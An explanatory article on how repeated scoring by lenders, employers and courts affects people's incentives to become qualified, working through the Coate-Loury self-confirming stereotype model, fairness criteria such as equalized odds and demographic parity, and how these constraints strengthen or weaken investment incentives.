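# Fairness incentives for myopic agents: how repeated classification affects the people being scored

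## Who responds, and who is short-sighted, when people are scored repeatedly

Banks, employers, colleges and rental hosts often turn what they know about an applicant into a score and accept those who score high enough. They do this repeatedly, and the people they score adjust. Some become better borrowers or workers, some raise their scores without improving, and some stop trying. Economists and computer scientists study what happens over many rounds, particularly whether a rule meant to treat groups fairly makes people more or less inclined to develop the qualities the bank or employer wants.

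### A lender over three rounds

Suppose a lender earns $1,000 when a borrower repays a loan and loses $3,000 when the borrower doesn't. The lender then wants to lend only to people with at least a 75% chance of repaying.

In the first round, the lender announces that it will lend to anyone with a credit score of 600 or more. Applicants have some time to react, and a few pay down their debts. A few open extra credit cards, which can raise a score without making anyone more likely to repay. Others see no way of reaching 600 and change nothing. Then 100 people apply, and the lender accepts the 40 who score 600 or more. Thirty repay and ten default, so the lender breaks even. It learns nothing about the 60 people it turned down, 20 of whom would have repaid.

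Before the second round, the lender reviews its records and finds that four of the ten borrowers who scored between 600 and 619 defaulted, so lending to that group lost money. The lender raises the threshold to 620. In response, some applicants just short of it work on their finances for a few more months, and others give up. This time 35 people qualify, and 32 of them repay.

Nine in ten of the lender's newest borrowers with scores just above 620 repaid. That is well over 75%, so the lender assumes the trend continues a little below 620 and lowers the threshold to 610 for the third round. This is partly a guess, because nobody with a score under 620 got a loan in the second round, and the lender's only evidence about people at 610 comes from first-round applicants, who were responding to a different threshold. It has no evidence about people under 600, and won't get any unless it lends to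 some of them.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) formalises this loop and shows how badly a lender can go wrong by refitting its model only on accepted applicants. In its example, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have one value of some feature, one in ten have the other, and the lender starts with a rule that accepts only the one in ten. All of its borrowers repay, so refitting makes the lender as confident as the model permits in a rule that rejects 90% of its good customers. Nobody in the example changes their behaviour, so the harm comes from the missing outcomes alone. The paper proposes giving each rejected person a range of possible repayment chances and fitting the model to the worst case within that range. This keeps the lender within a bounded distance of the result it would have reached with full information, and the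 bound tightens as the ranges narrow.

### The three parties

The *scored person* is the applicant, borrower or worker. They choose whether to become *qualified*, meaning to acquire the property the other side is looking for, such as the ability to repay. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which the other side sets the rule first and the scored person sees it before responding. Podimata adds that real applicants seldom know the full rule.

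The *decision-maker* is the lender, employer, college or host. It sees the score, and sometimes the person's group, and chooses whom to accept. It cannot see who is qualified when it chooses, and later learns this only about the people it accepted.

Some settings have a third party, called the *principal*, such as a platform or regulator that wants fair choices but does not make them. *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (Kannan, Kearns and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of Prosper, a site where individuals lend to one another, and Airbnb. Neither company can dictate whom its users lend to or host, but it can pay them to choose differently. The principal may see everything the decision-maker sees, or only whom the decision-maker chose.

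### One hundred applicants

A *score* is a number that summarises what the decision-maker knows about a person. People who are more likely to be qualified get higher scores. The *threshold* is the cut-off for acceptance. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, prove that no rule does better than a threshold for a lender who wants the most from the present round, provided that the chance of being qualified always rises with the score.

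Suppose someone could see all 100 first-round applicants, including what the rejected ones would have done. Half belong to group A and half to group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Qualified, rejected | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Unqualified, accepted | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the chance that the lender accepts a qualified person. Across everyone, it is 30 out of 50, or 60%. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the chance that the lender accepts an unqualified person, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. The gap between these rates determines how much a person gains by becoming qualified.

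Four fairness criteria recur in this literature, and each requires some rate to be the same in both groups. The lender meets two of them.

| Criterion | What must match | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal acceptance rates (demographic parity) | Share of the group accepted | 24/50 = 48% | 16/50 = 32% | No |
| Equal opportunity | TPR | 18/30 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% | Yes |
| Equal error rates (equalized odds) | TPR and FPR | 60% and 6/20 = 30% | 60% and 4/30 = 13% | No |
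| Predictive parity | Share of accepted people who are qualified | 18/24 = 75% | 12/16 = 75% | Yes |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also forbids perfect decisions whenever the groups repay at different rates. For example, a lender who knew exactly who would repay might accept 30 people from group A and 20 from group B, which would violate demographic parity but satisfy equalized odds.

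The meaning of predictive parity is less settled. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that some writers also want the same share of rejected people to be unqualified in each group. The lender fails this stricter standard, since 54% of the people it rejects in group A are unqualified, compared with 76% in group B.

The lender could equalise its error rates, but it would lose predictive parity. Hardt and colleagues show that a decision-maker can equalise error rates without building a new score, by adding some randomness to its decisions. Here the lender would turn away about one in seven of the group B applicants who pass and accept about one in five of those who fail. On average it would then accept 12 qualified and 9 unqualified people from group B, matching group A's acceptance rates of 60% for qualified people and 30% for unqualified people. But only 57% of its group B borrowers would be qualified,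 against 75% in group A. The lender's decisions about group B would also be less accurate, with no benefit to group A. Hardt and colleagues think this loss of accuracy can be useful, because a decision-maker who has to bear it has a reason to collect better data.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that the clash is a matter of arithmetic. Write *p* for the share of a group that is qualified (its *base rate*) and PPV for the share of accepted people who are qualified. Then in every group

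FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For group A this gives 1.5 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.30, and for group B 0.67 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.13, as in the table. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ unless there are no false positives.

Chouldechova derived this result to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that defendants labelled high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and when base rates differ that much, an imperfect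 tool cannot meet both standards of fairness.

All of this takes the base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, object that people often choose whether to qualify, and that they take the decision-maker's rule into account when they choose. The lender would then have partly caused the 60% and 40% in the example. Whether this holds depends on who in the model can respond, and to what.

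### Short-sighted applicants and short-sighted lenders

Someone is *myopic* if they choose what is best in the present round and give later rounds no weight. Either the decision-maker or the people being scored can be myopic, and the two are easy to mix up because papers use "agent" differently. Podimata calls the decision-maker the principal and the people being scored agents. Kannan and colleagues call the platform the principal and the lenders agents, so the "myopic agents" in their title are the lenders.

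A person being scored is myopic if they respond only to the current rule. The applicants who worked towards 620 in the second round were myopic because they did not consider how their repayments would affect the third threshold. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies the opposite case, someone who will be back and knows that the other side is learning. Such a person may accept a worse result now to mislead the learner, much as a regular customer might refuse a price they would be willing to pay, hoping for a lower one next time. Myopia looks like a fair assumption for one loan applicant among thousands, who barely moves the threshold, but a much weaker one for a large borrower who returns every year.

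A myopic decision-maker accepts whoever looks best on current data and never accepts anyone just to learn more about them. Suppose a lender can make one loan a month and has two regular customers, one who repays 90% of the time and one who repays 60% of the time. It has lent once to each, and the better customer defaulted while the other repaid. The better customer's average repayment rate is now zero. The other's average can fall but can never reach zero, so the lender never lends to the better customer again and never gets the evidence that would correct its mistake. The chance of this start is 10% times 60%, or 6%.

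Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, recount a classic example of this kind and ask whether the trap goes away when each chooser makes several decisions in a row, and so has some reason of their own to experiment. In their model the trap remains, since there is always some chance that the choosers permanently abandon the better option, and the expected loss grows in proportion to time. They list exceptions from earlier work, including settings where the options' features vary enough from round to round that even a short-sighted chooser learns by accident.

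Zhang and colleagues also describe their lender as myopic, but in their case because it ignores how its decisions today change the number of people who will be qualified tomorrow. Acceptance might give people the means to stay qualified, or it might leave them with less reason to try. The lender would learn nothing from experiments, because it already knows how likely a person with any given score is to be qualified.

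Kannan and colleagues study lenders and hosts who fail to experiment. Each uses the platform only occasionally and cares only about the current loan or booking, so each picks the applicant with the best estimated return, including any payment the platform adds. The applicants are *arms*, the computer science term for options that someone else may choose. Their features can vary from round to round in any pattern, but the link between features and repayment never changes, and no applicant invests, games the score or gives up. The paper's theorems therefore concern what a platform must pay to get short-sighted lenders to choose fairly. They do not show how applicants invest or whether fair lending produces more people able to repay.

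There is a little evidence that this sort of myopia matters in practice. Kannan and colleagues cite a study of Airbnb in which hosts with no previous experience of minority guests were more likely to discriminate. This could be because hosts never learn about guests they don't accept, or because these hosts were prejudiced all along.

### Two literatures

Economists studied these questions first. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) begins with Edmund Phelps, who argued in 1972 that an employer with only a noisy test to go on will also rely on the average of the applicant's group, and so treat two people with the same result differently. Kenneth Arrow showed a year later that groups can be treated differently even if they start out the same. If employers expect few skilled workers in a group, they offer its members less for skilled work, so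 fewer of them train, and the expectation comes true. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury formalized this in 1993 with a model in which workers decide whether to invest in skills and firms set a test-score threshold for skilled jobs.

Computer scientists came to the subject in the 2010s with a different concern, which was how to keep a classifier accurate when people alter their data to get past it. Podimata traces this field, *strategic classification*, to a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and others. In that work nobody's qualifications change, so every response is gaming; later papers let some responses be real improvement. Research on algorithmic fairness developed at the same time and mostly treated people's traits as fixed. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, call this the most significant difference between the fairness research and the economics,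 where traits often result from people's own investment. The gap has since narrowed. Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who choose whether to break the law, and place their model in the tradition of Arrow and of Coate and Loury. Four of the six researchers had also worked on the 2017 paper, in which applicants make no decisions.

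## When is becoming qualified worth the cost?

The lender in the example accepted 60% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones. Suppose a loan is worth $5,000 to anyone who gets one. Becoming able to repay raises an applicant's chance of a loan from 20% to 60%, so the expected value of applying rises from $1,000 to $3,000. The change is worth making for anyone who values the money, time and effort it takes at less than that $2,000 gain.

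Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, state the comparison in general terms. A person who qualifies can expect stake × TPR, minus the cost of qualifying. A person who doesn't can expect stake × FPR. Qualifying is worthwhile when the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means when

cost ≤ stake × (TPR − FPR).

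The right-hand side is the *incentive to qualify*. It is the same for everyone in a group, but costs vary. One applicant only needs to cancel a few subscriptions, while another would have to retrain for a better-paid job. This gives the size of the qualified group directly:

qualified share = share of people whose cost is at most stake × (TPR − FPR).

If 30% of a group can become able to repay for $2,000 or less, then 30% of the group will.

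A higher FPR weakens the incentive to qualify, because an unqualified person who is accepted gets the whole stake without paying the cost. Liu and colleagues assume that people judge their chances by how others in their group have fared, so each person's incentive depends on their own group's rates. In the lender's case, the incentive was $1,500 in group A, where the FPR was 30%, and about $2,300 in group B, where it was 13%.

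### Rules that are too easy or too hard

A lender gives applicants no reason to qualify if its TPR and FPR are equal. Both rates are 100% if it accepts everyone and 0% if it accepts nobody. They are also equal if it accepts half its applicants at random, since it then accepts 50% of the qualified and 50% of the unqualified.

To see what happens in between, take a score that runs from 0 to 1. Among qualified people the density of a score *s*, meaning how common it is relative to other scores, is 2*s*. Among unqualified people it is 2 − 2*s*. A score of 0.9 is then nine times as common among the qualified as among the unqualified, and a score of 0.5 is equally common in both. If the decision-maker accepts everyone above a threshold *t*, then

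TPR = 1 − *t*²,

FPR = (1 − *t*)²,

TPR − FPR = 2*t*(1 − *t*).

If the stake is 1 and people's costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the qualified share equals the incentive. For example, an incentive of 0.4 is enough for the 40% of people whose cost is at most 0.4.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Incentive to qualify | Qualified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accept everyone) | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
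| 0.2 | 96% | 64% | 0.32 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 9% | 0.42 | 42% |
| 1 (accept no one) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The qualified share peaks at a threshold of 0.5. Below 0.5, raising the threshold slightly excludes a larger fraction of the unqualified than of the qualified, because low scores are more common among the unqualified. Above 0.5, it excludes a larger fraction of the qualified. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, show that whenever higher scores are better evidence of being qualified, the incentive to become qualified rises with the threshold until it reaches the score that is equally common among qualified and unqualified people, and then falls.

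A threshold of 0.8 gives the same incentive to become qualified as a threshold of 0.2, but for the opposite reason. At 0.2, an unqualified person already has a 64% chance of being accepted. At 0.8, even a qualified person has only a 36% chance. So someone who knows only that few people in a group become qualified can't tell whether the threshold is too low or too high.

### How a belief about a group can come true

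The threshold has been arbitrary so far, but Coate and Loury explain where it comes from. In their model, an employer assigns each worker either to a basic job, which anyone can do, or to a better one, which only qualified workers do well. The employer sees the worker's group and a noisy test score. To interpret the score, the employer needs a prior belief about how many people in that group are qualified.

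Suppose the employer gains as much from accepting a qualified worker as it loses from accepting an unqualified one, and believes that 30% of a group is qualified. It then wants to accept anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified. A score of 0.7 has a density of 1.4 among the qualified and 0.6 among the unqualified. Since 0.3 × 1.4 and 0.7 × 0.6 are both 0.42, a worker with that score is as likely to be qualified as not, so 0.7 is the best threshold. If the employer believed that 50% of the group was qualified, the best threshold would be 0.5. In this example, the best threshold is 1 minus the share of the group that the employer believes is qualified.

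The employer's pessimism lowers the share of the group that qualifies from 50%, at a threshold of 0.5, to 42%, at a threshold of 0.7. That is still more than the 30% the employer expected. The employer would have predicted that 71% of the people it accepted would be qualified, but 80% are, so a careful employer would notice the error.

Coate and Loury look for *self-confirming* beliefs, which lead to a threshold that makes exactly the believed share of people qualify. In the example, a believed share π leads to a qualified share of 2π(1 − π), and the two are equal only at 0 and 50%. Zero is self-confirming because an employer who is certain that nobody is qualified accepts nobody, so nobody has a reason to qualify. In Coate and Loury's model, zero is always self-confirming if qualifying costs everyone something.

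In the example, an employer's pessimism is hard to sustain unless the employer is certain that nobody is qualified. A score close to 1 is almost proof of being qualified, so even a very doubtful employer accepts a few people. Some people can qualify at almost no cost, so even a small chance of acceptance persuades them to do so.

Milder pessimism can last if costs are concentrated at a few values. Suppose that 20% of people can qualify at a cost of 0.1, another 30% at a cost of 0.4, and the remaining half at a cost of 0.8. An employer who believes that half the group is qualified sets a threshold of 0.5. The incentive is then 0.50, so everyone with a cost of 0.1 or 0.4 qualifies, which is half the group, as the employer believed. An employer who believes that only 20% are qualified sets a threshold of 0.8. The incentive falls to 0.32, so only the people with a cost of 0.1 qualify, and this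 employer's belief is also correct.

Suppose two groups have exactly these costs and take the same test, but employers hold the optimistic belief about group A and the pessimistic one about group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified share, both believed and actual | 50% | 20% |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| TPR | 75% | 36% |
| FPR | 25% | 4% |
| Incentive to qualify | 0.50 | 0.32 |
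| Share of accepted people who are qualified | 75% | 69% |
| Employer's average gain per applicant | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The gap between the groups comes from people with a cost of 0.4, who train in group A but not in group B, though they are otherwise identical. Employers see no evidence against their beliefs, because the group B workers they accept succeed 69% of the time, as expected. As Coate and Loury point out, group membership is informative here only because employers expect it to be. An employer who attributes the gap to some inherent weakness of group B is therefore wrong about its cause, even though the employer's numbers are correct.

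In the pessimistic outcome, every worker in group B does worse than they would in group A, whatever their cost, and the employer earns less. Coate and Loury prove more generally that if a group has several self-confirming shares, workers and employers both do better at a higher one.

One employer among many can't get more group B workers to train by lowering its threshold for them, because workers train before they know which employer will consider them. In the example, an employer who lowered the threshold to 0.5 on its own would lose 0.05 per group B applicant instead of gaining 0.04. Coate and Loury note that this could be different for an employer dealing with its own long-term staff. If it understood the problem, it could try different promotion standards and see how people responded.

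More lending would tend to correct the mistakes of the short-sighted lenders that Kannan and colleagues study. Coate and Loury's employers, however, have accurate beliefs, and more data collected at the same thresholds would support those beliefs. If these employers are making a mistake, it is that they take the share of qualified workers as given when employers' thresholds help determine it.

### How easily the trap arises

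Coate and Loury show that a group has at least two self-confirming shares above zero under certain conditions. No score can be conclusive proof of being qualified, and costs and scores must vary smoothly. There must also be a threshold that would lead a larger share of the group to qualify than the employer must believe is qualified before it will use that threshold. Such a threshold is sure to exist if the stake is large enough, or if the employer's gain from accepting a qualified person is large enough compared with its loss from accepting an unqualified one.

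Suppose that, in the example with evenly spread costs, the employer loses three times as much from a wrong acceptance as it gains from a right one, as the lender did. The employer is now so cautious that no share above zero confirms itself. Doubling the stake restores a good outcome, with a self-confirming share of about 87%. A group can therefore be stuck at zero because the decision-maker has a lot to lose, and in that case a more optimistic belief would not last.

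### Where the idea came from

The central idea comes from Kenneth Arrow's *The Theory of Discrimination* (1971). Fang and Moro explain that in Arrow's model, employers' pessimism about a group lowers its wages because employers must pay to find out whether a worker is skilled, and they recover this cost by paying less to the skilled workers they find. Say a skilled worker produces $60,000 and each test costs $6,000. If half of a group is skilled, the employer runs two tests on average for each skilled worker it finds and can pay $48,000. If a fifth is skilled, it runs five tests and can pay only $30,000.

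Fang and Moro also point out that no unskilled worker in Arrow's model should want the skilled job, because they would end up with nothing, while the unskilled job pays a wage. Coate and Loury avoid this problem by giving everyone in the better job the same pay, whether or not they are qualified, and letting employers discriminate only over who gets the job. They also thought this was more realistic, since unequal pay for the same work is plainly illegal and fairly easy to detect.

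Foster and Vohra (1992), in *An Economic Argument for Affirmative Action*, had already modeled employers choosing whom to hire and workers choosing whether to train. The workers fall into two classes that differ only in their labels. Foster and Vohra showed that the model allows both an outcome with discrimination and one without it, and that the discriminatory outcome leaves some people worse off and nobody better off. They used this to argue for affirmative action, but Coate and Loury were less sure that it would work. Rakesh Vohra later co-wrote the 2017 paper on myopic lenders.

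### What the result depends on

The investment rule assumes people know their chances. If they don't, their decisions depend on what they think the threshold is. Suppose costs are evenly spread and the employer uses a threshold of 0.5, but the members of one group think it is 0.9. Only 18% of them qualify. Once the employer learns this, its best threshold for the group is 0.82, close to the 0.9 its members expected. Mistaken pessimism among the people being scored can therefore start the same process as mistaken pessimism among employers.

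The trap also requires a noisy score. Liu and colleagues prove that if some rule can tell perfectly who is qualified in every group, then the only possible outcome in which anyone qualifies is the one where everyone whose cost is below the stake does. A decision-maker who can see who is qualified doesn't need to rely on a belief about the group, unless it is certain that no one in the group is qualified. With a perfect test, everyone in groups A and B would qualify, since even the highest cost, 0.8, is below the stake of 1.

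Real scores are noisy, and often noisier for some groups than for others. *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome* (Komiyama and Shimao, 2018) adapts Coate and Loury's model to scores from a trained classifier. In one example, qualified people score one point higher on average than unqualified people in both groups, but the standard deviation is 1 point in one group and 10 in the other. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, the incentive to qualify is 38% of the stake in the first group and 4% in the second. The difference in noise is enough to produce this gap, even without pessimistic beliefs.

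It is less clear how much the results depend on investment being all-or-nothing. Fang and Moro describe a 1983 model by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz in which workers choose how much to train and their pay rises smoothly with their score. The employer pays a weighted average of the worker's own score and the group's average productivity, with more weight on the average when scores are noisier. Workers invest half of what they would with a perfect test if noise and ability have equal variance, and a third if the noise has twice the variance of ability. A pessimistic belief about the group's average lowers everyone's pay by the same amount but doesn't change the return on extra training, so the belief isn't self-fulfilling.

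The threshold may matter more here than the all-or-nothing choice. Ryoo (1995), in *Statistical Discrimination, Affirmative Action, and Mismatch*, also lets workers choose how much effort to make, but keeps a threshold for the better job. In that model, a higher threshold does discourage effort.

Coate and Loury assumed fixed wages and doubted that this affected their conclusions. Later work mostly supports them, but differs on who loses. In *Affirmative Action in a Competitive Economy*, Moro and Norman (1999) let firms compete for workers through wages and find that identical groups can still end up unequal, even when the model would have only one possible outcome if firms couldn't see group membership. Fang and Moro explain why with a later version of the model, in which firms need both skilled and unskilled labour. When more people in one group train, skilled labour becomes more plentiful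 and each skilled worker adds less to output, which weakens the other group's incentive to train. In Coate and Loury's model, group A would lose nothing if group B escaped the trap, but here it might, so the groups' interests can conflict.

Ryoo raises the more damaging objection that a different contract could remove the trap. Workers who take the better job would post a bond and lose it to the employer if they turned out to be unqualified. In the running example, a wrong acceptance costs the employer 1, and acceptance is worth 1 to the worker. With a bond slightly larger than 1, an unqualified worker would lose by taking the job and would turn it down. The employer would be covered against mistakes, so it could offer the job to everyone regardless of what it believed about their group. Qualifying would then be worth the full stake of 1, so everyone with a cost below 1 would qualify.

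Ryoo concludes that the contracts in Arrow's and in Coate and Loury's models might not survive in a real market. Some real contracts resemble the bond, such as a mortgage, where a borrower who defaults can lose the house. But many applicants couldn't afford a bond as large as the value of the job, and an employer who keeps the forfeited bonds has a reason to declare good workers unqualified. The bond also works only if workers know whether they are qualified. In Ryoo's own model they are unsure of their ability, and a better contract can't solve the problem.

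## How fairness constraints strengthen or weaken the incentive to qualify

Ryoo's bond would change the contract between employer and worker. Regulators more often leave the contract as it is and require the decision-maker to equalize some measure across groups, such as acceptance rates or error rates. Whether more people then qualify depends on how the constraint changes each group's TPR and FPR.

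A person qualifies if the cost is at most stake × (TPR − FPR). A constraint on decisions doesn't change anyone's cost and usually doesn't change the stake. When the stake is fixed, a constraint can raise a group's qualified share only by raising that group's TPR − FPR, and even then the share may not rise. In the example with costs of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, raising the incentive from 0.32 to 0.39 would lead no one else to qualify, because it is still below 0.4.

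Some fairness constraints fail this test. If the lender in the first example equalised its error rates by randomising its decisions about group B, the gain from qualifying would fall from about $2,300 to $1,500 in that group and stay at $1,500 in group A.

### The rule that encourages the most people

Jung and colleagues find that the rule that would lead the most people to behave well has equal error rates across groups, even if nobody requires them. In their criminal justice setting, people decide whether to commit a crime, and a court that knows each person's group convicts those against whom the evidence is strong enough. The groups differ in what their members stand to gain from crime, for instance because one has better access to legal jobs.

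In that paper, a "positive" is a guilty verdict. In a lender's terms, obeying the law counts as being qualified, and acquittal counts as acceptance. The stake is the penalty that an acquitted person avoids, and the cost of qualifying is whatever a person gives up by not committing the crime. Suppose the court convicts 80% of guilty people and 10% of innocent people. Jung and colleagues call these the true-positive and false-positive rates, which differ by 70 points. In a lender's terms, TPR is the share of innocent people acquitted, 90%, and FPR is the share of guilty people acquitted, 20%, so the gap is still 70 points.

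Their theorem assumes that scores depend on what people do and not on their group. Write *f*₁(*s*) for the density of a score *s* among qualified people, *f*₀(*s*) for its density among unqualified people, and *a*(*s*) for the chance that the decision-maker accepts someone with that score. Then in each group

TPR − FPR = ∫ [*f*₁(*s*) − *f*₀(*s*)] *a*(*s*) d*s*.

The decision-maker can use a different rule for each group, so it maximizes the total number of qualified people by maximizing the number in each group separately. A group's qualified share never falls when TPR − FPR rises, so the best rule for a group maximizes TPR − FPR. Accepting people with a given score raises this difference if the score is more common among the qualified, and lowers it if the score is more common among the unqualified. The best rule therefore accepts everyone whose score satisfies *f*₁(*s*) ≥ *f*₀(*s*) and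 rejects everyone else.

This rule does not depend on costs or stakes, and the two densities are the same in every group, so the rule is the same in every group. Every group therefore has the same TPR and FPR.

In the running example, where costs run evenly from 0 to 1, the best threshold is 0.5. Suppose that acceptance is worth 1 to people in group A but only 0.6 to people in group B, perhaps because employers promote them more slowly afterwards. A threshold of 0.5 gives both groups the same error rates, with TPR − FPR = 0.5, but 50% of group A qualifies and only 30% of group B, because acceptance is worth less to group B. No other threshold would raise either percentage.

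Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, describe equal error rates as fairness to individuals, because a person deciding how to behave faces the same odds in either group. They show that if people's preferences don't depend on their group, a rule must have equal error rates for nobody to wish, before the decision, that they belonged to the other group. In the example, preferences depend on the group, and people in group B would still rather be in group A.

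### Why using a group's average weakens the incentive

The rule that best encourages people to qualify ignores information that the decision-maker would like to use. Suppose an employer gains as much from accepting a qualified worker as it loses from accepting an unqualified one. It announces a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, and 30% of group B then qualifies. Once those workers have decided whether to qualify, the employer would do better to raise group B's threshold to 0.7, the score at which a group B worker is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified.

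But if group B's workers expect a threshold of 0.7, their TPR − FPR falls to 0.42 and only 25% of them qualify. The employer then prefers a threshold of 0.75, which discourages more of them from qualifying. The threshold keeps rising until it reaches 0.83 and 17% of the group qualifies.

Jung and colleagues explain that a group's base rate is evidence about each member, but no member can control it. A group B worker who trains has almost no effect on the group's average, yet needs a higher score because of that average. Groups with different base rates also have different thresholds, and at most one of those can be the threshold that most encourages people to qualify.

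The court in their model therefore has to set its rule before people act and keep to it afterwards. It chooses the rule for its effect on behaviour, so it is not myopic. Coate and Loury's employers are myopic in this respect, since they take the share of people who are qualified as given. In both models, the people being judged respond only to the rule they currently face.

A fair rule of this kind can look biased. With the same 0.5 threshold for both groups, a borderline worker has a 50% chance of being qualified in group A and a 30% chance in group B. Researchers and regulators often test for discrimination by comparing borderline cases, and here they would conclude that the employer favours group B. The rule also violates predictive parity, because 75% of those accepted from group A are qualified, compared with 56% from group B. Jung and colleagues suggest comparing error rates instead,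 partly because it is hard to tell who the borderline cases are. But a lender who never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid will find error rates hard to measure.

A more basic limitation is that few decision-makers want as many people as possible to qualify. In *Classification in Equilibrium*, Penn and Patty (2025) use the same investment rule but allow the decision-maker other goals, including accuracy. In the running example, an employer who cared only about accuracy could be perfectly accurate by rejecting everyone, because nobody would then qualify.

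In Penn and Patty's model, some people would qualify without any reward, so rejecting everyone would produce mistakes. The most accurate rule may then be to accept people with *low* scores. This discourages people from qualifying, which makes the population more uniform and easier to classify. Maximizing accuracy can also lead a decision-maker to reward high scores in one group and low scores in another. Penn and Patty prove that some other goals rule this out, such as keeping the qualified share of accepted people above a set minimum.

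### When one group's scores are noisier

If scores are noisier in one group, the decision-maker can't give that group as strong an incentive to qualify. Suppose in both groups, scores follow a bell curve and qualified people average one point higher than unqualified people. The standard deviation is 1 point in group A and 2 points in group B.

| Rule | TPR − FPR in group A | TPR − FPR in group B |
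|---|---|---|
| Best rule for each group | 0.383 | 0.197 |
| Same FPR in both groups (35%) | 0.381 | 0.196 |
| Equal error rates (best case) | 0.197 | 0.197 |

Equalising both error rates halves the incentive in group A without raising it in group B, because the decision-maker can only match the groups by making worse use of group A's scores. Equalising only the false positive rate barely reduces the incentive. Jung and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of single-peaked score distributions, equalising either error rate alone always leads more people to behave well than equalising the incentive does, though fewer than the best separate rules would.

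Error rates can also differ under the best rule when neither group's scores are worse overall. Jung and colleagues give an example in which the noise in one group is a mirror image of the noise in the other. The best rule then gives both groups the same incentive, but through different combinations of TPR and FPR.

The theorem also holds only if the decision-maker examines both groups equally often. If police search 20% of one group and 10% of another, equal error rates in court give people in the second group half the incentive to obey the law. Jung and colleagues add to the model police officers who want as many successful searches as possible. The court's best rule still has equal error rates among the people searched, but the officers concentrate their searches on whichever group offends more until both groups have the same crime rate. This can be the best or the worst way to divide the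 searches, depending on how the gains from crime vary within each group.

Jung and colleagues accept that scores and searches will seldom be this even-handed. They suggest treating unequal error rates as a warning that either the rule is bad at encouraging people to qualify or the evidence is worse for one group. If the evidence is the problem, they would look at how people collect it before constraining the decisions.

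### How equal acceptance rates can backfire

Coate and Loury considered requiring employers to use the same threshold for both groups, but rejected the idea because a regulator would need to see everything the employer saw. They compared the task to judging whether a university had applied the same standard in two tenure decisions. Equal acceptance rates are much easier to enforce, since the regulator only has to count the applicants and acceptances in each group.

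This constraint can close the gap between groups. In the earlier trap, two identical groups faced thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, and the employer accepted 50% of group A and 10% of group B. Suppose group A is so much larger that the employer adjusts only group B's threshold. Because the employer believes that 20% of group B is qualified, it has to lower the threshold to about 0.36 to accept half the group. The incentive rises to 0.46, which is enough for everyone with a cost of 0.4, so half the group qualifies. The employer then revises its belief to 50% and sets a threshold of 0.5 for both groups. The thresholds would stay there even if the regulator dropped the constraint.

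Coate and Loury show that it can also go wrong, even with identical groups. In their example, workers take a test that can give an unclear result. Suppose that 30% of qualified workers get an unclear result and the rest pass, while 20% of unqualified workers get an unclear result and the rest fail. Acceptance is worth 0.7 to a worker, and the cost of qualifying is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across workers. The employer gains two-thirds from accepting a qualified worker and loses 1 from accepting an unqualified one, so it is worth accepting workers with unclear results if at least half the group is qualified.

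If the employer accepts unclear results, all qualified workers and 20% of the others get the job. The incentive is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so 56% qualify and the employer is right to accept unclear results. If the employer rejects unclear results, 70% of qualified workers and none of the others get the job. The incentive is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 49% qualify and the employer is right to reject unclear results. If group A is in the first situation and group B is in the second, the employer accepts 65% of group A and 34% of group B.

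Now a regulator requires equal acceptance rates. Accepting group B workers with unclear results brings the group's rate to only 59%. To close the rest of the gap, the employer must either accept group B workers who failed or reject group A workers with unclear results. Suppose there are 10,000 workers and 95% of them are in group A. Closing the gap by one percentage point then requires rejecting 95 group A workers, at a total loss of about 9, or accepting 5 group B workers who failed, at a total loss of 5. The employer therefore chooses to accept group B workers who failed, starting with 14% of them.

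An unqualified worker in group B now has a 31% chance of getting the job, so fewer people bother to qualify. To keep the acceptance rates equal, the employer has to accept more of those who fail, which discourages still more people from qualifying. The process settles when the employer accepts 21% of those who fail. Acceptance rates are then equal at 65%, but the qualified share of group B has fallen from 49% to 44%.

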